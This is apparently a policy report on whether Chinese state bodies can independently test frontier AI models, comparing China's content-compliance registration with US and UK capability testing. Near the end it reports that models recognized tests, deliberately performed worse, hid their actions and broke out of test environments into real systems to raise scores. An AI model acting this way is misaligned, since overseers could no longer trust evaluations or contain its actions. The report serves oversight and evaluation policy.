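# Whether Chinese state bodies can independently assess frontier AI capabilities

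## What does it mean for a state to assess an AI model independently?

An independent assessment of an AI model judges what the model can do using access, tests, skills and tools that its developer does not control. Britain, the United States and several other countries have set up public institutes to make such assessments. In February 2025 China launched its self-described counterpart to them (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). China's strongest models come from commercial firms such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. It is unclear whether any part of the Chinese state can measure those models itself, or could tell if one firm had pulled ahead of the others.

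Independent assessment matters because the Chinese state has a great deal of power over Chinese AI developers and needs to know when to use it. A regulator that cannot measure capability might leave alone a developer whose newest model can break into computer networks, or clamp down on one that has exaggerated what its model can do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that governments and companies already base some highly consequential release decisions partly on evaluations. Assessment also matters for diplomacy. After the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that such talks will be hard to sustain unless each side has institutions that can evaluate models and have enough authority to speak for their government.

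Much of China's capacity to assess AI models, if it exists, may be secret. A public document can show that a Chinese body tests models, but the lack of one is weak evidence that it doesn't, especially for the intelligence services and the military.

### Kinds of model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model with capabilities at or near the highest anyone has reached at the time. Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who has the weights can run and test the model without the developer. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model is available only through its developer's service. An internal model is used in-house by its developer and has not been released.

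These categories largely determine what access a government tester can get. US officials could download the weights of a Z.ai model from a public website and run them on servers they chose. Nobody outside a firm can do that with an internal model unless the firm cooperates, is compelled to provide access, or has its weights stolen. Cooperation has been limited even where outside testing is common. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) identifies few third-party evaluations with access to developers' live internal systems.

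### How a capability evaluation works

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when someone tries hard to get its best performance. Evaluators usually choose tasks, elicit the model's ability, score the results and then compare them with those of other models. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes good practice at each stage. The network has ten members, including Britain, Japan, the United States and the European Union. One real example of an evaluation is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main civilian tester of AI models.

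To choose tasks, an assessor first decides what to measure. CAISI picked nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, covering cyber operations, software engineering, science and mathematics. The choice matters because old benchmarks become saturated, meaning they no longer separate good models from better ones. On one set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, so the results are almost useless for measuring the gap between them. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model must rewrite a software tool in another programming language, they scored 41.7% and 78%, respectively.

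Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing power and further training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Small choices can change the result. For example, GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5 to 10% when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had recommended for mathematics. Testers also have to decide how much text a model may produce while working on a problem, since a higher limit generally improves performance but costs more. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to tune such settings on some tasks and report results from others, because settings tuned on the final test items can overfit and give a misleading score.

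Some scoring is mechanical. On PortBench, for example, CAISI counts how many hidden test cases the model's rewritten program passes. Open-ended answers need a grader, which is often another language model. Testers should check the grader's marks against human judgment. They should also read the transcripts, since a model can score well by finding the answers online or by disabling a test it would otherwise fail.

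To compare models across many benchmarks, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the whole table of results. The probability that a model solves a task is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The odds that a model succeeds at a task are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has an even chance of success. A given gap in ability between two models multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point gap corresponds to a tenfold difference in the odds. By this measure, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

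Giving each model a single score is convenient but hides how its capabilities differ between domains. On CAISI's separate scale for cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. This put its lag at about four months in cyber operations, compared with about six months overall.

### Capability, compliance and leads

A compliance test checks whether a model's answers obey rules, such as China's rules on political content. Developers and regulators may also call this "safety testing", and it is easy to confuse with a capability evaluation. The clearest difference is how each treats a refusal. A model that refuses to answer a forbidden question passes the compliance test, but in a capability evaluation the same refusal keeps evaluators from seeing what the model can do. For that reason, CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards of the American closed models when it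 measured them in its GLM-5.2 comparison.

The distinction matters in China because the country's most developed testing regime was built around compliance. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the internet regulator spent most of the past five years on "content security", meaning the political risks of what models produce. Over roughly the last two years, it and its subordinate bodies have widened their attention to include AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents. Compliance testing gives officials contact with developers and some practice in handling models, which may help with this wider work, but it does not measure how capable a model is.

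A capability lead is the margin by which one developer's best model, released or not, exceeds its rivals' best. Establishing one requires comparable tests of every serious rival, so even a good measurement of one model is not enough. The size of the margin also depends on the tests. DeepSeek's own results implied that its V4 Pro model was about two months behind the leading American models, while CAISI (2026) estimated a lag of about eight months. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that V4 Pro was comparable on 70 narrow cyber tasks to a model released five months earlier. These figures measure somewhat different things, so they do not necessarily conflict, but an official who saw only one of them would have a badly incomplete picture.

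All three comparisons also leave out any models the firms were using only internally. To know that a Chinese developer had pulled ahead of its domestic rivals, a government would need to test each firm's best internal model. If even one firm withheld its best model, the government could not be sure of the ranking.

### Five requirements for independence

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) defines independent evaluation as work in which evaluators can use their own judgment about methods and findings, and communicate the results, without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. It adds that evaluators must be able to repeat their tests and continue the work over time. A state that may want to act on what it learns therefore needs five things: access to the model, tests the developer has not seen, skill in eliciting the model's capabilities,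 computing power and tools, and authority to act on the result.

Testers can have different degrees of access to a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, in which testers send questions and read the answers, from grey-box access, which also shows them some of the model's internal signals, and white-box access, which lets them inspect the whole model and train it further. Deeper access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability. The time they are given also matters, and UK AISI and the research group Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that private evaluators mostly depend on the goodwill of a few companies. A state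 may be able to order a firm to provide access, but that power is of little use if officials do not know which model to ask for.

Unseen tests protect against a developer that has trained on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and against one that reports only its best subjects. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On the private PortBench, they scored 44% and 60%. Memorization could explain the difference, but DeepSeek's model also trailed on a cyber benchmark that CAISI classes as public, so some of the gap between the developer's results and CAISI's probably reflects which skills DeepSeek chose to report. In either case, a government that only reruns the developer's tests will tend to reach the developer's conclusions.

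Skill in elicitation is harder to acquire than a set of test questions. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, and the tester may not notice. Developers know their own models best, and even CAISI, with full control of GLM-5.2's weights, used the settings that Z.ai recommended. This is sensible, but it means that nearly all testers are only partly independent of developers in elicitation. Testing is also harder when models behave differently because they recognize a test.

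Independence also depends on who controls the machines that run the test. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers it had set up itself, using advanced Nvidia chips. A tester that uses someone else's service has to trust that the service is supplying the full model, and according to the International Network's guide, different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. Their sample is small and comes from a setting very unlike China's, but the mechanism they describe applies anywhere, because whoever supplies the machines or the model access can limit what the tester runs.

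Authority to act on the result belongs on the list because a state measures models to decide something, such as whether to delay a release or demand better security. Authority does not affect a measurement's accuracy, but a tester without it can be right and have no effect. The Asia Society analysis describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both Washington and Beijing, where the people who understand model testing often lack power and the people with power often lack testing skill. CAISI, for example, cannot license a model or block its release.

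In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the testers met some of these requirements but not others. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, with the weights due by July 27, and the two institutes published their findings on July 23. They had experienced staff and some private tests, but the way the model was hosted allowed them to run only some of their cyber evaluations. Their overall cyber score is therefore based on a single public benchmark of 41 tasks and has a wider margin of error than the scores of other models. They still got a useful result from a simulated attack on a company network, in which Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Neither institute had any authority over Moonshot. A Chinese ministry might have ample authority over the company, but it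 is uncertain whether it could run the tests.

### The Chinese bodies

No single Chinese agency has the job of evaluating frontier models. As of June 2026, the Asia Society analysis concluded that Beijing still lacked a clearly empowered evaluator of frontier AI risk. That judgment rests on open sources, and Sheehan cautions that parts of his own map of the bureaucracy are informed speculation. The main bodies are these:

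- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the internet and data regulator, the lead author of the country's binding AI rules, and the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace. The standards committee TC260 and the cybersecurity coordinator CNCERT work under it.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the industrial use of AI. Its research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), helps set standards and tests models; ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a round for which companies register their models and receive certificates.
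- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing institutions, reportedly under the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. The network does not itself test models, although several of its members do.
- The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is the civilian intelligence service and takes part in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities. Its minister, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).
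- The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) runs the police and, through its Cybersecurity Protection Bureau, regulates the security of company networks.
- The People's Liberation Army (PLA) answers to the Central Military Commission, whose Science and Technology Commission watches for commercial breakthroughs and connects them to military users.

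## What has independent testing taken in the United States and Britain?

The United States and Britain have well-documented government testers of frontier AI, which makes them a realistic standard for judging China's. Both can measure a Chinese open-weight model within weeks of its release without the developer's help. They need the developer's consent to test closed models from American companies, and the public sees much less of those results.

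### The two institutes

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. By late October 2026 its name had changed to CAISSI, but it published all the assessments described here as CAISI. Asia Society describes it as the US government's largest pool of expertise in testing frontier models.

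OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have voluntary agreements that let CAISI evaluate advanced models. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for access to major new models before and after release, but not for public transparency about the testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Before CAISI took its current name, it and UK AISI ran at least two joint tests of unreleased models.

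Building these tests takes specialist skill. The Kimi K3 assessment used a cyber range, a simulated company network, with about 20 machines. UK AISI and CAISI estimated that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack.

The cost of the work is harder to establish. CAISI disclosed the types of chip it used for its GLM-5.2 assessment, but not the number of chips, the number of staff or the budget. Asia Society notes that the agreements with developers have strengthened the case for substantially more funding, since CAISI must now evaluate systems that cost billions of dollars to train.

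Recruitment has been a problem too. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the administration. The Commerce Department replaced him with Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's science office. Frontier developers are an obvious source of people who can test these models, but hiring from them can compromise a testing body's independence, or at least its political standing.

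### Measuring Chinese models without their developers

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. The evaluation compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models, including GPT-5, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. Two months later, it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. CAISI has since assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

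In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI worked only from the downloaded weights and sent no questions to Z.ai's own service. It ran a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seemed to give its users that version. To check for mistakes in the setup, CAISI first reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. It then gave each model the same limits. On PortBench, for example, each model had a budget of one million tokens (short pieces of text). Text a model read counted for less than text it wrote.

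The table gives CAISI's results outside mathematics, as percentages. Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model that the company initially released only to selected users.

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
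| PortBench | Rewrite software tools in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | Answer olympiad-level science problems | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

These results gave officials information that Z.ai had not provided. The company had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Z.ai had published no benchmark results for cyber capabilities or resistance to misuse. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused to help build a working attack when the task was not framed as openly malicious.

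CAISI finished the assessment 22 days after the model's release. The more limited Kimi K3 assessment took a week and still produced specific findings. In 41 ExploitBench tasks, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the benchmark's most serious outcome. The strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average. On the simulated network, however, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

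The assessments also rank Chinese developers against each other. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) notes that CAISI then judged Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. A foreign government can therefore follow part of the competition among Chinese firms using only what they release.

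Other testers can check the results, since anyone can download the same weights. UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, while CAISI's comparison implied about four. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

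The most recent British result concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November 2026. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Moonshot model matched the June Anthropic model on three new cyber ranges. UK AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same, while the capabilities available to anyone who downloads a model had grown.

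### Criticisms of the evaluations

Asia Society calls some American assessments of Chinese models "politicized", and the presentation of the first DeepSeek report supports that charge. MeriTalk reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promoted the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI".

There is less reason to think that politics has distorted the measurements themselves. Not all of CAISI's later findings have favored American companies. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro more cost-efficient on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model in the comparison. The Chinese model cost between 53% less and 41% more, depending on the task, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The British and Epoch estimates of the cyber gap are also close to CAISI's or somewhat larger. If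 CAISI were exaggerating the American lead, those estimates would probably be smaller than its own.

CAISI's methods for assessing GLM-5.2 have weaknesses. Eight of the nine capability benchmarks are public, so developers could have trained on them. OpenAI created two of those eight, and its GPT-5.5 was one of the models compared. CAISI also left each model's built-in refusals in place and does not describe any further training to draw out hidden ability, so a determined user might get more from GLM-5.2 than the testers did.

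Scores can also shift between tests of the same model. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint assessment published later that month. The gap is too small to change the ranking, but it is a reason to give little weight to differences of a few points. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, software and token budgets.

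Even the assessments of Chinese models depend partly on American companies. CAISI could measure GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission, but to measure how far GLM-5.2 was behind the American frontier, CAISI needed special access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which it reached through cloud services.

The US government is trying to expand its set of tests. In July 2026 NIST announced a platform that will grade models on exclusive data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). Companies supply some of the material. *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (FedScoop, 2026) describes a test of chemistry risks from Scale AI, a private firm. This may be a sensible way to get specialist questions, but the government then has to judge whether the supplier's test is sound.

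### Classified nuclear testing

Some dangerous capabilities are hard to test in public. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester may need classified information, and publishing the test could help a weapons program.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, has worked with the national laboratories since April 2024 to assess Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological proliferation risks in a Top Secret environment. NNSA and Anthropic also built programs called classifiers that detect dangerous nuclear requests, and are sharing the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In mid-2026, Asia Society described NNSA and the Energy Department as the only parts of the US government that had run classified evaluations of frontier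 models on an ongoing basis.

The program shows that a security agency can combine secret expertise with access to a private company's model. But the program depends on Anthropic's cooperation, and outsiders cannot judge how good the tests are. This work is known only because the participants chose to disclose it, so a public search could easily miss a state's testing capacity.

### The June 2026 executive order

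On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which extended classified testing to cyber capabilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

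A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order expressly does not authorize a mandatory licensing or preclearance system.

A draft from May allowed up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order's maximum of 30 days is much longer than the few days UK AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a developer can decline to provide any access, which the Congressional Research Service warns could leave gaps in coverage. It also notes that the order relies on existing appropriations, so it is unclear who will pay for the new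 work.

The White House said on August 3 that it had finalized the framework. It did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

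Secrecy makes the process hard to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to the NSA both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it, because no outside body can catch its mistakes. This dual role does make the NSA independent of developers. The paper proposes that federally funded research centers, which already have secure facilities and do not rely on AI developers for money, act as assessors.

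### The pause in CAISI's publications

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who should review powerful models and how much the public should see. On June 30 Senator Budd's office released its *CAISI Letter* (2026), which asks the White House to let CAISI publish where possible and praises the center's public comparisons of Chinese and American models.

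The pause was short, at least for Chinese models. NIST (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17, and the Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 assessments followed in July and September. Every model assessment that NIST has listed since the reported pause concerns a Chinese model. CAISI may well have continued to test American models privately, but much more is now public about how the US government measures foreign open-weight models than about how it measures American companies' unreleased models.

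### Scoring the testers

The five requirements for independence give quite different results depending on what a tester is trying to measure.

| Requirement | CAISI and UK AISI, testing Chinese open-weight models | CAISI and UK AISI, testing closed American models | NNSA and NSA, testing in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Full, once the weights are public | By agreement with the developer | By agreement; up to 30 days under the order |
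| Unseen tests | Some | Some | Probably, but outsiders cannot check |
| Elicitation | Skilled, but uses developers' settings | Skilled, but needs developers to lift safeguards | Unknown |
| Computing power and tools | Testers can run the model on their own servers | CAISI has used outside cloud services | Unknown |
| Authority to act | None over Chinese firms | Cannot block a release | NSA can designate a model but the order gives it no power to block one |

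No body in the table fully meets all five. The testers come closest with open-weight models, because they can control the machines and repeat the work whenever they like. A Chinese institute with skilled staff and enough chips could do the same with the models Chinese firms release.

The people who do the testing have the least authority, although the American government as a whole has more. In 2026 it used export-control law, rather than CAISI's agreements with developers, to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 because it feared that adversaries could get around the model's safeguards.

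The Western standard is lower for unreleased models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by companies or assessors they select. That overlooks the work of CAISI and UK AISI, but even these institutes see an American company's unreleased model only if the company agrees. If Chinese officials can compel access, they have an advantage over their American and British counterparts.

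## What must Chinese developers show the state before release?

A Chinese company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must first register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and show that its answers comply with the country's content rules. No publicly known rule requires the company to demonstrate how capable the model is. The company does not have to register a model that only its own staff use.

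Registration has given Chinese officials far more routine contact with developers than American or British testers have. By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had registered, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. Another 435 applications and features that use registered models had completed a separate, simpler filing.

### Registering a public service

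The duty to register comes from the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other ministries issued in 2023. Article 17 applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people, and in practice officials treat nearly any public chatbot as one. The process has four main steps:

1. The provider assesses its own service or pays an outside firm to do so. The resulting report runs to more than 100 pages and covers matters such as the origin of the training data and the model's results on content-safety benchmarks.
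2. The provider files with the CAC's office in its province. Along with the report, it hands over its user agreement, its instructions to the people who label data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also gives officials a test account or a similar way to question the model.
3. Provincial officials review the documents and question the model themselves. They can send the application back for changes.
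4. The central CAC reviews the application, may test the service again, and adds successful applicants to a public list.

The public lists give each model's name, the company, its location and the date. They don't show how the model performed in tests or what officials asked it.

The Financial Times described some of these tests in July 2024. Officials asked models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. They also reviewed training data and safety procedures. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that a CAC team had audited the company in its conference room. The company failed the first time, for reasons it found unclear, and took months to pass.

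Besides accepting a company's paperwork, CAC officials can question the service using prompts that the developer has not seen. Unlike CAISI, they can also keep a service off the market. But their access is more limited than what CAISI has with an open-weight model, because they question a finished service with its filters switched on, usually running on machines that the developer controls or rents.

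### What counts as a pass

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, sets the detailed test. It published the test as a technical document, TC260-003, in February 2024, then turned it into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, with largely the same thresholds. The standard took effect in November 2025. "GB/T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but a company that wants to register has little reason to ignore it.

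The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or harming the country's image, and nine concern discrimination. The others cover commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. The provider must build three banks of questions and draw a random sample from each. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical chatbot that passes.

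| Test | Smallest permitted bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Hypothetical chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives acceptable answers across all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable | 912 of 1,000 (91.2%) |
| Refuses questions it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused | 288 of 300 (96%) |
| Answers questions it should answer | 500 questions | 300 | No more than 5% refused | 12 of 300 refused (4%) |

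This chatbot gave 88 unacceptable answers in the main test and would still pass, since the standard allows up to 100. The third test prevents a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything. It uses questions on subjects that a cautious model might otherwise avoid, such as Chinese history, culture and political institutions.

The main test focuses mostly on politics and discrimination. It must include at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in those two groups, or at least 850 in total, but only 20 for each of the other 14 risks. Providers must also have people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% of those items must be acceptable.

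A model slightly below the 90% mark can pass a 1,000-question test by luck. If a company draws its questions from a very large bank, a model that gives acceptable answers 89% of the time will reach 90% in about one test in six. A company that runs its own test could draw another sample after failing, which is one reason the officials' own questions matter.

None of these numbers measures capability, so all three scores could stay the same if a far more capable model replaced the hypothetical chatbot. GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview, for example, were far apart in CAISI's hacking tests, but models at either level could pass the Chinese test. The 2024 document told providers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help make biological weapons, but it set no question quota or pass mark for any of these dangers.

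Officials may test more than the standard requires, especially now that their attention has widened beyond content. But CAC staff see gaps in the present system. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's Data and Technology Support Center, called for regular professional testing to detect poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to check the strength of models' safeguards. The remarks appear in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻. If the CAC still lacks routine tests of safeguards, it probably does not have a mature program for measuring dangerous capabilities, although a small or secret one is possible.

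### The exemption for internal models

Article 2 of the Interim Measures excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a model and have its own engineers use it to write much of the company's code without registering anything.

A company's best model may spend months in internal use, and the CAC would first encounter it when the company filed to offer it as a service. This is a serious gap for a state that wants to know who leads. It is also unclear how much new testing a model receives if it replaces an older one in a service that is already registered.

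The exemption limits only the duties in the Interim Measures, and the Chinese state has other powers. Once a company offers a public service, Article 19 lets the authorities inspect that service. The provider must explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, the rules for labeling the data and how its algorithms work, and must supply technical and data support. An ambitious regulator could perhaps use this article to ask for much deeper access than a test account, but there is no public evidence that the CAC has done so to measure a model's capabilities.

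In late 2025, a group of Chinese legal and industry experts wrote in Science that China's rules focus on companies that provide AI services and exempt both scientific research and the open release of models. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, summarized their article. On the experts' reading, a company that only publishes weights has no service to register. Developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot also run public chatbots, so they still have to deal with the CAC.

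### Reporting after release

Article 14 of the Interim Measures also sets duties for providers once a service is running. A provider that finds illegal content must stop the model from producing it, remove it, correct the problem through further training or other means, and report it to the authorities. If users break the law with the service, the provider must warn or restrict them, keep records, and report the violation.

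TC260 added more detail in September 2025 with a practice guide on responding to AI incidents. It covers harmful content, data breaches and attacks on AI systems, and sorts incidents into four levels by the importance of the affected service, the business loss and the harm to society. The highest level includes large-scale misinformation that threatens national security. Under the guide, companies should notify regulators of significant incidents. A model that shares hacking techniques counts as a content incident, but AI Safety in China found only brief references in the guide to AI-driven cyberattacks and none to loss of control or other dangerous misuse.

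The reporting system is likely to miss a capability that has not yet caused harm. Suppose a developer finds in an internal test that its newest model can break into a company network without help. The developer would probably not have to report this, because no attack or public service failure has occurred and the guide is written for service providers. Separate rules on software vulnerabilities might require the developer to report the flaws the model found, but not the model's ability to find them.

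Courts also put some pressure on developers. Under an opinion issued by the Supreme People's Court, the provider of a software-based AI service is liable for harm only if it is also at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). This gives companies a reason to test their models before release and keep a record of the tests, but it doesn't give the state a test of its own.

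### Broader concerns, few new duties

China's written rules now mention far more than political content. In October 2025, the legislature added Article 20, on AI, to the Cybersecurity Law. Under this article, the state will support AI research, data and computing power, improve ethics guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and oversight. The article is in a chapter on what the state should promote and, as AI Safety in China points out, creates no new binding obligations for developers. It could support a future testing program but does not set one up.

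The CAC has been cautious about new binding law since it issued the Interim Measures. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC instead exerts its influence through TC260, which now revises its AI Safety Governance Framework every year. The second version, released in September 2025, refined the risk classes and introduced principles for grading risks, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

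Framework 2.0 discussed loss of human control and warned that open-source models would make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models.'" The Carnegie Endowment notes that the framework's only proposed countermeasure was to strengthen assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation models and open-source models. The framework did not name a body to carry out this assessment.

TC260 released the third version of its AI safety governance framework on September 14, 2026. The drafters included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Center, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) on 新华网, the website of the state news agency Xinhua. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) notes that developers of closed models design the safety mechanisms alone, and that outsiders find these hard to audit. It also describes evaluation awareness,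 citing industry reports of models that recognized a test and deliberately performed worse or hid their actions. In other cases, models broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that such behavior raises new problems for the validity of safety tests.

Framework 3.0 warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate. Much of that improvement would happen inside companies, where the research exemption applies. The framework's safety guidelines for model research and development cover an earlier stage than registration does, but they are voluntary.

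Wen Yuheng, an AI law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that it is guidance rather than mandatory law, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies told 央视新闻 that the evaluation system combines companies' self-assessment, third-party verification, and review and spot checks by regulators. This resembles registration, where the developer does most of the testing and officials check some of it. Li did not say whether the spot checks would measure capability.

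### The new standards group

Turning such guidance into usable tests is largely the job of a new group, WG9. TC260 announced it on March 20, 2026, as its first working group devoted to AI safety. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, chairs it. AI Safety in China lists four vice-chairs:

- Zhang Zhen of CNCERT, the cybersecurity coordinator under the CAC.
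- Wei Kai of CAICT, the research institute under the industry ministry, which released its own expanded safety benchmark in February 2026.
- Sheng Xiaobao of the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security.
- Hou Yuanwei of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which foreign analysts link to the Ministry of State Security.

WG9's membership is probably more important than anything it has published so far. Its members come from the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the police and a security testing center, and its leader is a scientist whose laboratory builds and tests models. At the first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring how countries could recognize each other's evaluation results, which would require China to have results of its own.

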